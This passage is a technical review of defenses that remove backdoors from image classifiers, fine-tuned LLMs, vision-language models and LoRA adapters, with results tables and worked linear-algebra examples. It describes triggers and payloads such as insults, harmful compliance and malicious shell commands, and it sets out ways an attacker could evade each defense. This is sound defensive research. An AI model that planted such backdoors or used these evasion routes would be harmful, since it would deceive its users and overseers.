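| Blend | 99.67 / 93.45 | 1.30 / 90.55 | 2.28 / 88.55 | 4.42 / 87.79 | 2.64 / 90.62 |
| Input-aware | 99.60 / 94.33 | 6.08 / 93.02 | 1.52 / 91.97 | 1.27 / 90.55 | 0.94 / 93.14 |
| WaNet | 99.32 / 93.71 | 0.90 / 93.17 | 0.34 / 91.55 | 1.64 / 89.68 | 1.79 / 91.51 |
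| Trojan | 99.99 / 93.58 | 4.42 / 90.01 | 2.25 / 92.64 | 1.42 / 90.34 | 1.08 / 91.39 |
| Clean-label | 99.99 / 93.22 | 1.85 / 91.71 | 7.18 / 90.27 | 2.04 / 89.18 | 2.13 / 92.01 |
| Average | 99.42 / 93.74 | 4.68 / 91.43 | 2.26 / 90.53 | 2.35 / 89.33 | 2.18 / 91.82 |

Clean and Compact matched the methods that use clean data, which is a good result for a repair without any. On average, its ACC was only 0.4 points higher than NAD's and 1.3 points higher than ANP's, though Phan and colleagues claim a lead of at least two points over the methods with clean data. Against WaNet, NAD did better on both ACC and ASR. In all-to-all versions of four attacks, Clean and Compact averaged 1.6% ASR and 92.5% ACC.

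Clean and Compact had its largest advantage over CLP on CIFAR-100, where its ACC averaged 67.1% over four attacks, against 51.4% for CLP. Both kept the average ASR below 4%. The comparison across other architectures on CIFAR-10 is less dependable because CLP has identical results for ResNet-34 and MobileNet-V2 in the BadNets test, and for ResNet-34 and VGG-19 in the input-aware test.

### Results with compression

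Clean and Compact lost little accuracy when it also made the network smaller. The cells again give ASR / ACC for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Before repair | Half the size | A third | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.96 / 94.13 | 2.88 / 92.16 | 1.30 / 91.25 | 0.71 / 90.77 |
| Blend | 99.67 / 93.45 | 4.02 / 91.01 | 2.49 / 90.48 | 2.54 / 89.13 |
| Input-aware | 99.60 / 94.33 | 0.90 / 92.93 | 0.70 / 92.84 | 0.60 / 92.70 |
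| WaNet | 99.32 / 93.71 | 1.41 / 92.38 | 2.40 / 92.72 | 1.10 / 92.28 |

Shrinking the network to a quarter of its size cut its parameters from 11.17 million to 2.78 million and made it run 1.83 times faster. By contrast, Phan and colleagues report that with ANP and CLP, ACC fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing, in almost every test at half the size.

That comparison is weak evidence of how well ANP and CLP repair backdoors, because neither method is meant to compress a network. CLP deletes the filters with the largest norms, and at its usual setting it can delete at most a tenth of a layer. To delete half, it has to remove many of the filters that the network uses most, while Clean and Compact drops the network's smallest components. Zheng and colleagues had already shown that CLP destroys a network if $u$ is close to zero. A fairer test would repair the network with CLP and then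 compress it with an ordinary low-rank method.

Phan and colleagues also tested the rival methods with their distillation step added, but without compression. This made little difference to ANP and harmed CLP, whose ACC on BadNets fell from 88.5% to 80.3%. They suggest that CLP did worse because it removes parts of the batch-normalisation layers, which both the synthetic images and the distillation depend on.

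### Do triggers use the most amplified directions?

Phan and colleagues' direct evidence for the assumption comes from a network backdoored with WaNet. As they lowered the threshold, the last convolutional layer's activations on triggered images shrank towards their level on clean images, where they hardly changed, and the ASR fell steadily. Large components therefore carried much of this trigger's effect.

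The large singular values also contributed to ordinary classification. In the ablation, shrinking them without distillation reduced WaNet's ACC from 93.7% to 88.1%, even though the average strength of the clean activations barely changed. Distillation then raised ACC to 91.5%. A lower threshold removes more of the backdoor but also reduces accuracy more.

Shrinking also left part of the backdoor in place. The ASR was 14.3% for BadNets and 10.8% for Blend after shrinking, and distillation then reduced it to 4.5% and 2.6%. Distillation without shrinking left the ASR between 79% and 100%, so the method needs both steps. The low final ASR is therefore not evidence that the trigger relied only on the largest singular values.

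An attacker who knows the rule can try to avoid large singular values. Phan and colleagues tested this by shrinking the large components at the end of each training epoch, so that the backdoor had to form without them. Clean and Compact still reduced the ASR to between 1.6% and 3.8%. But Phan and colleagues do not report the ASR of these networks before repair or after the defense's shrinking step alone. The attack may have been weak before repair, or distillation may have caused most of the reduction.

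An attacker could mount a stronger attack by adding a penalty on large singular values to the training loss. Yoshida and Miyato proposed such a penalty for ordinary training in 2017. Phan and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot control the standardised singular values directly because they are not differentiable, but a positive singular value is differentiable whenever it differs from the others, and its derivative with respect to the weights is $u_iv_i^{\top}$.

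The attacker can also spread the amplification over many layers, so that no single layer needs an unusually large singular value. The bound behind CLP is a product over layers, so ten layers that each amplify the trigger by a factor of 1.26 together amplify it about tenfold. An attacker could also design a backdoor that becomes active only when someone compresses the network by reducing its rank.

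The original tests of all three methods used fairly small convolutional image classifiers. In larger models, the size of the singular values may not be enough to reveal a backdoor. It would not have revealed the one in Yang and colleagues' vision-language model, whose update differed from a clean one mainly in its directions, a pattern they call direction hijacking.

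## Repairing a fine-tuned model when a clean base model exists

Many models in use are fine-tuned copies of an open one such as Llama. If an attacker plants a backdoor during the fine-tuning, a defender with a copy of the original weights can look for it in the weight update,

$$\Delta W=W'-W_{\text{base}},$$

where $W'$ holds the suspect weights. If the base model is clean, the backdoor must have come in with this update.

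The fine-tuning update doesn't include what the model learned in its original training, so the repairer only has to tell the backdoor apart from the task learned in fine-tuning. Deleting the whole update restores the base model, which removes the new task along with the backdoor, so a good repair deletes much less.

The WeightWatch monitor uses the same subtraction to find directions to watch. Three papers from 2026 use the subtraction to edit the weights, but differ in how they choose which parts of the update to remove.

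### Scoring the update against simulated backdoors

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, present ProtoPurify, a repair for language models. They have in mind a company that cleans models for its customers. The company knows which base model a customer started from, but not the trigger, the attacker's intended output, the training data, or even whether the model classifies text or writes it. To learn what backdoors do to the weights, the company plants some itself:

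1. Take a public dataset and a known attack. Fine-tune the base model on a poisoned version of the data and, with the same settings, on the clean version.
2. Subtract the clean model's weights from the poisoned model's. What both models learned about the task largely cancels, which leaves a "backdoor vector".
3. Repeat this with other triggers and attacks, about 50 times per dataset, and average the vectors. The average is the prototype for that dataset.
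4. When a customer submits a model, pick the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to the model's update.

Subtracting the clean model in step 2 was essential. When Chen and colleagues subtracted only the base model, the prototypes also included what the models had learned about the task. The repair then left ASRs of 46% to 74% on SST-2 and reduced clean accuracy to below 25% on Emotion, a dataset of texts labelled by emotion. Averaging the vectors also worked better than principal component analysis, which first subtracts the average and so discards what the vectors have in common.

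The repair does not edit the lowest layers, because they handle basic features of language and changing them can make the output incoherent. To choose the starting layer, ProtoPurify computes the cosine similarity between the update and the prototype in each layer. The similarity is fairly steady in the lowest layers and then rises sharply. The repair starts at the first layer whose similarity is well above both the average of the lowest layers and the similarity of the layer just below it. This was layer 4 for Emotion and layer 6 for SST-2, so most of the model could still be edited. Starting higher preserved more accuracy but removed less of the backdoor.

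From the starting layer upwards, the repairer decomposes each matrix's update into parts $\sigma_iu_iv_i^{\top}$ and scores each part by its overlap with the prototype's entries for that matrix, $P$:

$$c_i=|u_i^{\top}P\,v_i| .$$

If a part's score is far enough above the matrix's average, the repairer multiplies its singular value by $1-\alpha$. For example, suppose that

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

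The part of size 4 scores 0.1 and the part of size 1 scores 0.8. If only the second score exceeds the threshold, $\alpha=0.9$ reduces the smaller part from 1 to 0.1 and leaves the larger one unchanged. The score does not depend on $\sigma_i$, so the method can find a backdoor in a small part of the update. Chen and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ between 0.9 and 1. An $\alpha$ above 1 reverses the part instead of removing it, and clean accuracy soon collapses.

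They tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on five text-classification datasets, using for each dataset only prototypes from the others. The attacks were BadNets; BadEdit, which writes the backdoor directly into the weights; CBA, which needs several triggers in different parts of the prompt; and VPI, which uses a topic as the trigger. Each cell gives ASR / ACC in per cent, averaged over the five datasets.

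| Attack | Llama 3: before | Llama 3: after | Mistral: before | Mistral: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 / 87.7 | 8.4 / 85.0 | 86.7 / 85.4 | 12.0 / 83.9 |
| BadEdit | 89.1 / 65.0 | 9.2 / 70.3 | 96.4 / 70.8 | 9.4 / 66.4 |
| CBA | 99.9 / 92.6 | 9.7 / 89.3 | 93.6 / 91.4 | 14.0 / 88.8 |
| VPI | 99.8 / 84.2 | 13.0 / 79.0 | 98.6 / 83.0 | 21.8 / 81.7 |

These results are good but weaker than the paper's abstract, which claims an ASR below 10% and a loss of less than 3% in clean performance. Only 16 of the 40 individual tests ended with an ASR below 10%, and in 17 tests accuracy fell by more than three points. The worst ASR was 33% and the largest loss was 9.6 points. The clean accuracies are also uncertain, because for four repairs on SST-2, an ablation gives the same ASRs as the main results but clean accuracies two to seven points lower.

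The method also depends on how closely the simulated attacks resemble the real one. CBA and BadEdit kept ASRs of 24% to 37% when the prototype was made from ten randomly chosen backdoor vectors, compared with 5% to 12% when the ten vectors used the right kind of trigger. Chen and colleagues do not report excluding the attack under test from the main prototypes, so the table may overstate how well ProtoPurify handles an attack that nobody has simulated. Their chat experiments, which used prototypes from classification data and included two attacks not in the table, are more encouraging. ASRs fell from between 60% and 100% to between 6% and 9%, and no clean score fell by more than 4.4 points.

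The scores may not identify backdoors specifically. The average score was 0.49 for clean fine-tuned models, 0.54 for models with the CBA backdoor and 2.11 for models with BadEdit, so a CBA update scores about the same as a clean one on average. Because the threshold is relative to each matrix's own scores, parts of a clean update can exceed it too. Repairing clean models lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on Emotion and 2.6 on SST-2.

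Once the prototypes exist, a repair takes five to ten minutes. Making the prototypes takes dozens of training runs per dataset, and the company has to repeat this for every base model its customers use.

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPurify against an attacker who knows about it and tries to make the backdoor survive by enlarging the parts that resemble the prototype. When the attacker enlarged them by 20%, the average ASR after repair was only 8% to 11%. Enlarging them by 50% cut clean accuracy on Emotion to 48%. They did not test the more obvious strategy of training the backdoor into directions that score low against the prototype.

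### Comparing two updates by their angles

OrthoPurify, which Yang and colleagues designed for vision-language models, compares the suspect update with a clean one and needs no library of simulated backdoors. The defender makes the clean update by fine-tuning the base model for eight steps on 64 clean examples. The resulting pseudo-benign model is far from fully trained, but it shows the directions in which clean training would move the weights.

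For each matrix, the defender takes the ten input singular vectors with the largest singular values from each update. Principal angles measure how far apart the subspaces spanned by these two sets are. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each of the other nine is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen.

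A case with two vectors in each set shows why this is better than comparing the vectors one by one. Suppose that the pseudo-benign subspace is the plane spanned by $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and that the suspect update has the input singular vectors

$$v_1\approx(0.71,\ 0.35,\ 0.61),\qquad v_2\approx(0.71,\ -0.35,\ -0.61).$$

Each singular vector is about 38° from the pseudo-benign plane, so neither looks very unusual. But the suspect plane also contains $(1,0,0)$, which lies in the pseudo-benign plane, so the first principal angle is 0°. The perpendicular direction in the suspect plane, $(0,\,0.5,\,0.87)$, is 60° from the pseudo-benign plane. The two planes differ only in this direction, and each singular vector contains only part of it.

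If the columns of $V_s$ and $V_c$ are the suspect and pseudo-benign vectors, the singular values of $V_s^{\top}V_c$ are the cosines of the principal angles. In the example, these cosines are 1 and 0.5.

OrthoPurify treats every direction with a principal angle above 50° as belonging to the backdoor. With these directions as the columns of $D$, the repaired weights are

$$W_{\text{new}}=W'-\Delta W\,DD^{\top}.$$

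This projection acts only on the update, so the layer still processes an input along a flagged direction exactly as the base model did.

### Direction hijacking

Yang and colleagues chose 50° after comparing the top five directions of backdoored updates with those of fully trained clean ones in LLaVA-1.5 7B. In this model, a small module called the adapter or projector translates image features into a form the language model can use, and the attacker fine-tunes only that module. For each of the six attacks tested, most principal angles were below 30° and one was above 70°.

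The backdoor redirected a few directions that clean training would have used for the task, which Yang and colleagues call direction hijacking. It added no rank or energy (the sum of the squared singular values), since the two kinds of update had nearly identical singular values. Removing the hijacked directions reduced the ASR to about zero. Keeping only these directions also gave a low ASR, so the backdoor relies on the rest of the update as well.

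A pseudo-benign model can replace a fully trained clean one because gradients computed on similar data tend to point in similar directions from the start of training. More training makes the update larger but hardly changes its main directions. The hijacked directions found with a pseudo-benign model trained for only two steps had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to those found with the fully trained one.

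The main tests used LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B, with the attacks BadNets, Blend, WaNet, ISSBA, TrojVLM and VLOOD. ISSBA hides a text string in each image. TrojVLM and VLOOD use a visible patch but insert the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal answer. The table gives averages over the six attacks. The captioning score, CIDEr, measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100.

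| Model and task | ASR before | ASR after | Clean score before | Clean score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 96.0 | 0 | 120.8 | 126.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 97.5 | 0 | 72.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 99.1 | 0 | 62.8 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 99.0 | 0 | 84.1 | 83.5 |

OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero in all 24 tests, which means only that the phrase "you have been hacked lol" no longer appeared in the answers to triggered images. Its largest loss on clean inputs was 8.8 points, on question answering with a LLaVA model backdoored by VLOOD. A version of CLP adapted to these models left an ASR of at least 93% in every Qwen3-VL test, so large norms did not reliably indicate the backdoor there.

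OrthoPurify also reduced the ASR to zero for both attacks tested when the attacker fine-tuned all of LLaVA rather than just the adapter. When the attacker had altered only the vision encoder, the ASR fell from 96.9% to 6.8%.

### Does it matter which directions go?

Deleting several directions from an update could disable a backdoor just by damaging the model, so Yang and colleagues ran a control. OrthoPurify had removed between three and seven directions from LLaVA's captioning update, depending on the attack. For each attack, they instead removed the same number of directions, chosen either at random from the top ten-dimensional subspace or as those most closely aligned with the pseudo-benign update.

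Removing directions at random produced an attack success rate (ASR) anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the draw, with averages for the six attacks ranging from 37% to 71%. The result therefore depends on which directions are removed, not just how many.

Removing the best-aligned directions left ASRs of 72% to 93% for BadNets, Blend and TrojVLM, but reduced the ASR to 4.5% for VLOOD and to zero for WaNet and ISSBA. It also did more harm to captioning. For WaNet, the captioning score fell from 121.5 to 110.3, whereas removing the hijacked directions raised it to 126.2. Removing directions that mostly serve the task can therefore disable some backdoors, because those backdoors use them too.

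A direction can have a large angle without belonging to a backdoor. Yang and colleagues applied OrthoPurify to clean fine-tuned models, and it found directions to remove in every case. Three of the four models scored slightly higher afterwards, but LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 71.0 to 66.9. Clean data from a different source can also make the comparison less accurate. With pictures from another dataset, OrthoPurify still reduced the ASR for BadNets to zero, but the captioning score fell from 121.5 to 111.8 instead of rising to 125.9.

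An attacker can also exploit the fixed threshold. Yang and colleagues trained BadNets backdoors with a penalty on changes outside the pseudo-benign subspace, which made the principal angles smaller. At moderate penalties, OrthoPurify's usual 50° threshold left the ASR above 91%. Lowering the threshold to 20° reduced the ASR to zero, with captioning scores between 116 and 123. A stronger penalty destroyed the backdoor during training. They advise a defender who suspects such an attack to lower the threshold as long as the clean score remains acceptable, but a defender cannot tell from the clean score that the 50° threshold has failed.

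### Deleting the largest parts of the update

*ProjLens* (2026) uses the same subtraction to study how backdoors work in the projector of LLaVA-1.5 7B. The researchers fine-tuned the projector, which has two weight matrices, on data with about 10% poisoned examples. For each matrix, they took the difference between the poisoned and original weights and subtracted the largest parts of that difference from the poisoned weights. This needs the original projector but no clean data or prototype.

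The experiments used four planted backdoors. The first makes the model refuse to answer when an image contains faint noise. The second adds a fixed sentence to the caption of any image with a green patch. The third makes the model describe a pink elephant in response to a small icon, and the fourth makes it comply with harmful requests in response to an oil-painting style. The table shows the effect of removing parts from whichever matrix gave the better result.

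| Backdoor | Score | Before removal | Largest part removed | Best result, up to five parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Correct answers | 6.0% | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| Harmful compliance | Harmless answers | 28.9% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| False caption | CIDEr | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Added sentence | CIDEr | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

These scores appear to be for triggered images, because the same backdoored models did much better on ordinary ones. The refusal model, for example, answered 66.7% of ordinary questions correctly. If so, removing a single part largely restored normal answers for two of the four backdoors. The false-caption model recovered less than half of its ordinary score of 0.95, and the added-sentence model barely improved. *ProjLens* does not report the ASR after removal or how removal affected performance on ordinary images.

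The better matrix to edit also depended on the backdoor. For the refusal backdoor, removing the largest part from the second matrix restored accuracy to 65.6%, but removing it from the first restored accuracy to only 20.8%. For harmful compliance, editing the first matrix worked better, so a defender without triggered images would not know which one to edit.

The researchers also tried to transplant the refusal backdoor into the original projector. Adding only the largest part of each matrix's update gave an ASR of zero, but adding the three largest parts gave 75.4%. One part of an update can therefore be necessary for a backdoor without being enough to produce it.

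### Do the largest parts carry the backdoor?

The results from *ProjLens* seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues. In *ProjLens*, deleting the largest part of an update disabled some backdoors. Yang and colleagues found that the singular values looked normal and that the backdoor was in directions that need not rank near the top. When OrthoPurify compared only the top three directions, several attacks kept a high ASR, and it had to compare ten to remove them all. WeightWatch also found a telltale direction that ranked twelfth.

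Both papers subtract the weights from before fine-tuning. *ProjLens* calls these the "clean" projector, though they were not fine-tuned on clean data. Both updates therefore contain changes for the task as well as the backdoor, and the largest part may belong mainly to the task. The papers also agree about the spectrum, since no singular value in *ProjLens* was unusually large. In three of its four backdoors, the largest part held only about 20% of the update's energy.

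The papers used different tests. If deleting a part disables the backdoor, then the backdoor depends on that part, but the part may not exist because of the backdoor. For example, the WaNet and ISSBA backdoors failed when Yang and colleagues removed directions that clean training also used, and the captioning score fell by 11 points in both cases. *ProjLens* has no clean fine-tuned projector for comparison and reports no scores on ordinary images after the repair, so its largest parts may be ones that clean training uses too. The papers also differed in their triggers, tasks and desired outputs, which could explain some of the disagreement.

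In the earlier example with parts of size 4 and 1, the choice of reference model changes which part ranks first. If the larger part is the task and the smaller one the backdoor, subtracting the base model leaves both, with the task on top. Subtracting a model fine-tuned on the same clean data would leave only the backdoor. ProtoPurify can build its prototypes with the second subtraction because the company trains both models itself. A customer's model has no clean counterpart, so the matrix ProtoPurify edits is the difference from the base model.

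Deleting the largest parts of the difference between the fine-tuned model and the base model may remove the backdoor, but it may also remove much of what the owner fine-tuned the model to do.

### If the base model has a backdoor

All of these methods fail if the backdoor was already in the base model. Write the base weights as $W_0+B$, where $B$ is the backdoor, and let clean fine-tuning add $T$. The update is then

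$$(W_0+B+T)-(W_0+B)=T .$$

If the base model is itself poisoned, the backdoor cancels out of the update, which is the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights, so no edit that deletes parts of the update can remove it. Deleting the whole update only restores the poisoned base model. Simulated attacks and pseudo-benign training do not help, because the models they produce start from the same poisoned weights.

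The repair could even make the backdoor stronger. For example, if the base model responds to the trigger with a strength of 3 and fine-tuning weakens this by 2, the update contains a part of −2 along the trigger's direction. Removing that part raises the response from 1 back to 3.

Yang and colleagues rely on the original weights of well-known models being public, which lets a defender detect tampering by comparing a supplied copy with the release. This check can't detect a backdoor that was already in the release. Chen and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker enters at the fine-tuning stage, and neither team tested a poisoned base model. That threat is realistic enough that Luong and Chen designed RoRA for it.

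## Removing a backdoor direction found from activations

A defender who knows the trigger can look for the backdoor by comparing the network's activations on triggered and ordinary inputs. This doesn't require a clean base model, so in principle it also works when the base model itself is poisoned.

### The difference of means

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers read. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the sum before layer $\ell$, then

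$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+W^{\text{attn}}z^{\text{attn}}+W^{\text{ff}}z^{\text{ff}} ,$$

where the attention and feed-forward blocks compute the vectors $z$, and the two output matrices turn them into additions to the stream.

The defender records $h_\ell$ for many ordinary prompts and for the same prompts with the trigger, and averages each group. The content of the individual prompts largely cancels in the difference between the averages, $\mu_t-\mu_o$, which leaves what the trigger adds. Dividing by its length gives the direction to remove:

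$$d=\frac{\mu_t-\mu_o}{\|\mu_t-\mu_o\|}.$$

Suppose that the ordinary average is $(4,\,-3)$ and the triggered average is $(7,\,1)$. The difference is $(3,\,4)$, which has length 5, so $d=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Projecting $d$ out of what one of the output matrices writes gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\1&-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=(I-dd^{\top})W=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&4\\-0.6&-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column loses its component of 2 along $d$. The second column was already perpendicular to $d$, so it stays the same. Other layers add to the same stream, so the defender has to edit many of them, usually with a new $d$ for each layer.

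The method assumes that the trigger shifts the activations of all prompts in roughly the same way. If it shifted half of them by $(3,\,4)$ and the other half by $(-3,\,-4)$, the average activations with and without the trigger would be equal, and the method would find no direction to remove.

### The overlap with refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used the same edit to suppress a chat model's ability to refuse requests, removing a single direction from its weights. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* found that backdoor directions overlap with the directions involved in refusal. In a Gemma 3 4B model that insulted the user whenever the trigger appeared, projecting out the backdoor direction alone reduced the ASR to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful responses to harmful prompts by 14 percentage points.

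One likely reason is that the averages cover the tokens of the model's response. The direction therefore reflects both whether the trigger is present and how an insult differs from an ordinary answer.

*LoRA-Patch* (2026) reports a related effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Each of five backdoored LoRA adapters moved the model's refusal directions further from the base model's than an adapter trained on a clean task did. The comparison included only one clean adapter, so it's unclear how much other harmless fine-tuning would move these directions.

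In the example above, let the refusal direction be $r=(1,\,0)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $d$. The first column of $W$ has a component of 2 along $r$ before the projection and 0.8 after it, so an input that relied on this column to trigger a refusal loses 60% of its signal.

### NEEDLE's two edits

NEEDLE removes the backdoor direction while keeping four refusal directions fixed. Its backdoor direction $b$ is the difference of means $d$ minus any part of $d$ that lies along the ordinary average. In the example, $d$ has no such part, so $b=d$.

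The first refusal direction is also a difference of means, between responses that refuse harmful prompts and responses that comply with them, again corrected for the average activation. To find other differences between refusals and compliance, NEEDLE pairs refusals with compliant responses, takes the difference for each pair, and removes the average difference and the first direction from each one. An SVD of what remains gives three more directions, and all four form the columns of $R$.

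The first edit changes each attention and feed-forward output matrix to

$$W^{(1)}=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b ,$$

where $u$ is the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside the refusal subspace. The edited matrix writes nothing along $b$ and exactly as much as before along each refusal direction. With $r$ as the only refusal direction in the example, $u=(0,\,0.8)$ and the first column becomes $(2,\,-1.5)$. It still writes 2 along $r$, and its component along $b$ is $0.6\times2-0.8\times1.5=0$.

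Protecting refusal requires a larger edit. The first column moves by 2.5 instead of 2, and in general the change grows by a factor of $1/\|u\|$. If the backdoor direction lay entirely within the refusal subspace, $u$ would be zero and the formula would give no edit.

The second edit corrects drift. Changing one layer alters the inputs to the next, so the refusal signal can change even when every matrix treats a given input correctly. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order and records the activations again after each one. For every token it measures how far the refusal components have moved from those of the unedited model. It then adds $V\hat C$ to the feed-forward output matrix, with

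$$V=R-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}R)}{\|u\|^2},\qquad \hat C=SZ^{\top}(ZZ^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $S$ are the required corrections, and the columns of $Z$ are the feed-forward activations for the same tokens. $\hat C$ is the standard ridge regression solution for predicting the corrections from the activations, with $\lambda$ keeping the coefficients small. $V$ restores refusal without restoring the backdoor. In the example, $V$ is $(1,\,-0.75)$, which has a component of 1 along $r$ and none along $b$.

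For the insult backdoor in Gemma, protecting one refusal direction reduced the rise in harmful responses from 14.0 to 11.6 points. Protecting four reduced it to 6.7 points, and the drift correction brought it down to 5.8. Most of the benefit therefore came from protecting several directions, although this test covered only one backdoor.

### Results on two models and six attacks

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B to do one of three things when triggered: insult the user, refuse the request, or insert a secret key into code. They used two kinds of trigger for each, BadNet and Sleeper. ASR averaged above 99% before the repair. In the table, capability loss is the average relative fall in benchmark scores, in per cent. The last figure for each model is the change in the rate of harmful responses, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements.

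| Attack | Gemma: ASR | Gemma: capability loss | Gemma: harmful responses | Qwen: ASR | Qwen: capability loss | Qwen: harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, BadNet | 3.0 | 0.2 | +5.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | +4.0 |
| Insult, Sleeper | 0.5 | 1.2 | +3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −28.5 |
| Refusal, BadNet | 0 | 1.6 | +9.1 | 11.5 | 0.1 | +2.5 |
| Refusal, Sleeper | 6.5 | −0.7 | +4.3 | 15.5 | 1.5 | +1.7 |
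| Code, BadNet | 0 | 0.2 | +0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Code, Sleeper | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 1.3 | −2.0 |
| Average | 1.7 | 0.5 | +3.9 | 5.0 | 0.7 | −3.7 |

The refusal backdoors were the hardest to remove because the first edit keeps whatever the matrices write along the refusal directions for every input. On triggered inputs, this preserves some of the refusal that the trigger causes.

Qwen's average improvement in safety comes from one test, in which harmful responses fell by 28.5 points. Across the other tests, they rose by 1.2 points on average. Even the fall is a reason for caution, because NEEDLE is supposed to leave refusal unchanged.

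The fairest comparison is with overwrite fine-tuning, which also uses the trigger. It inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to answer them normally. Its average ASR was about 29% on Gemma and 30% on Qwen, nearly all of it from code injection. Its ASR was 84% to 92% on the four code tests, but lower than NEEDLE's on seven of the other eight tests. The difference on code may partly reflect the data, since overwrite fine-tuning used general instructions while NEEDLE estimated its code-injection directions from coding prompts. But on the refusal backdoors, overwrite fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 12 to 19 points.

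*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) presented BD-VAX, a method that needs no trigger. It plants its own backdoors to learn which components to suppress and then fine-tunes the model. In the same tests, it did worse at removal, leaving an average ASR of 38% on Gemma and 28% on Qwen.

### Cutting both ends of a LoRA adapter

In October 2026 the same two researchers proposed a second method, null-space projection, for LoRA adapters. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, give its formula as

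$$\Delta W'=(I-UU^{\top})\,\Delta W\,(I-VV^{\top}).$$

The columns of $V$ are input directions that the adapter should ignore, and the columns of $U$ are output directions that it should not write. For example, with $U=(1,\,0)$ and $V=(0,\,1)$,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{becomes}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left-hand projection clears the first row and the right-hand projection clears the second column.

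Fu and Gao reproduced the method in two versions, each using one input direction and one output direction. The first took the directions from the largest singular vectors of the adapter's update, so it needed no prompts. The second took them from differences between activations with and without a trigger. They tested both on a rank-8 adapter for Qwen2.5 0.5B that made the model produce a malicious shell command when a prompt ended with a certain code comment. Both versions reduced the attack success rate to zero, but a little further training restored the backdoor.

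In the first version, projecting out both singular vectors of a matching pair has the same effect as projecting out one, because either projection deletes the pair's whole component. The edit is then the same as deleting the largest component of the update, as *ProjLens* did. The second projection removes something more only when at least one of the directions comes from elsewhere, such as from activations.

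### Filtering activations instead of weights

A defender can also leave the weights alone and remove the direction each time the network runs. Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines*, do this for image classifiers that respond to between two and eight different triggers. They record the final convolutional layer's activations on triggered images, subtract the average activation on clean images, and compute the SVD of the resulting matrix. The 18 leading directions form the columns of $V$. The filter then changes every activation $h$ to

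$$h'=h-0.78\,VV^{\top}h ,$$

which removes 78% of its component in those directions.

The filter leaves the backdoor in the weights, so anyone who copies the network without the filter gets a working backdoor. In ResNet18, only pooling and a linear layer follow the filter, so a defender could in principle build the filter into the linear layer's weights, but the published method does not.

Across six architectures on CIFAR-10, the filter reduced ASRs of 94.2–99.8% to 0.9–4.0%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average. Chatterjee and colleagues chose the number of directions with a ResNet18 that had four triggers:

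| Directions filtered | Share of energy | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 94.2% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 94.1% | 1.9% |
| 18 | 62.2% | 94.0% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 78.1% | 92.0% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 86.5% | 57.0% | 1.2% |

Filtering more than 18 directions removed no more of the backdoor and eventually ruined the classifier. The construction of the matrix probably contributes to this. The method subtracts one average from the activation of every triggered image, rather than that image's activation without the trigger, so ordinary differences between images also enter the SVD.

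The accuracy figures need checking. For the same architecture, number of triggers and poisoning rate, they are 94.0% on validation images and 98.4% on test images. The backdoored ResNet-18 networks averaged 99.1% before filtering, while those of Phan and colleagues had about 94% on this dataset.

### How many directions, and in which layers

Removing one direction is often enough, but whether it works depends on the model and the trigger. Fu and Gao also tested an edit of their own, which removes one output direction from each of an adapter's matrices. It reduced the ASR to zero in six of seven model configurations. In the seventh, Spark-X2.6-4B, the training trigger still worked every time. Stopping it required shrinking the whole adapter to 30% of its size, which suggests that the backdoor used all eight of the adapter's dimensions. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, removing one direction left an ASR of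 54% for a trigger based on double negatives, while removing six from each side of the adapter reduced it to zero.

Each matrix in an adapter also needs its own direction. When Fu and Gao used one direction for all matrices with outputs of the same length, the attack success rate fell only from 60% to 24%, whereas separate directions reduced it to zero. Outputs of the same length can represent different things, since one matrix may compute attention queries while another writes to the residual stream. NEEDLE can use one direction for both the attention and feed-forward output matrices in a layer because both add to that stream.

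The evidence on which layers to edit is mixed. For the insult backdoor in Gemma, editing NEEDLE's usual range of layers 12 to 34 left an ASR of 3%. Editing layers 1 to 22 reduced it to zero but raised the capability loss from 0.2% to 3.5%. Fu and Gao limited the total size of the change and compared groups of layers in Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has 24 layers. Editing only the last eight left an ASR of 12.5%, but editing only the first eight raised it from 60% to 71%. The two studies used different edits and each tested one backdoor, so the best choice of layers remains unclear. Both suggest that editing early layers is more likely to disturb ordinary behaviour.

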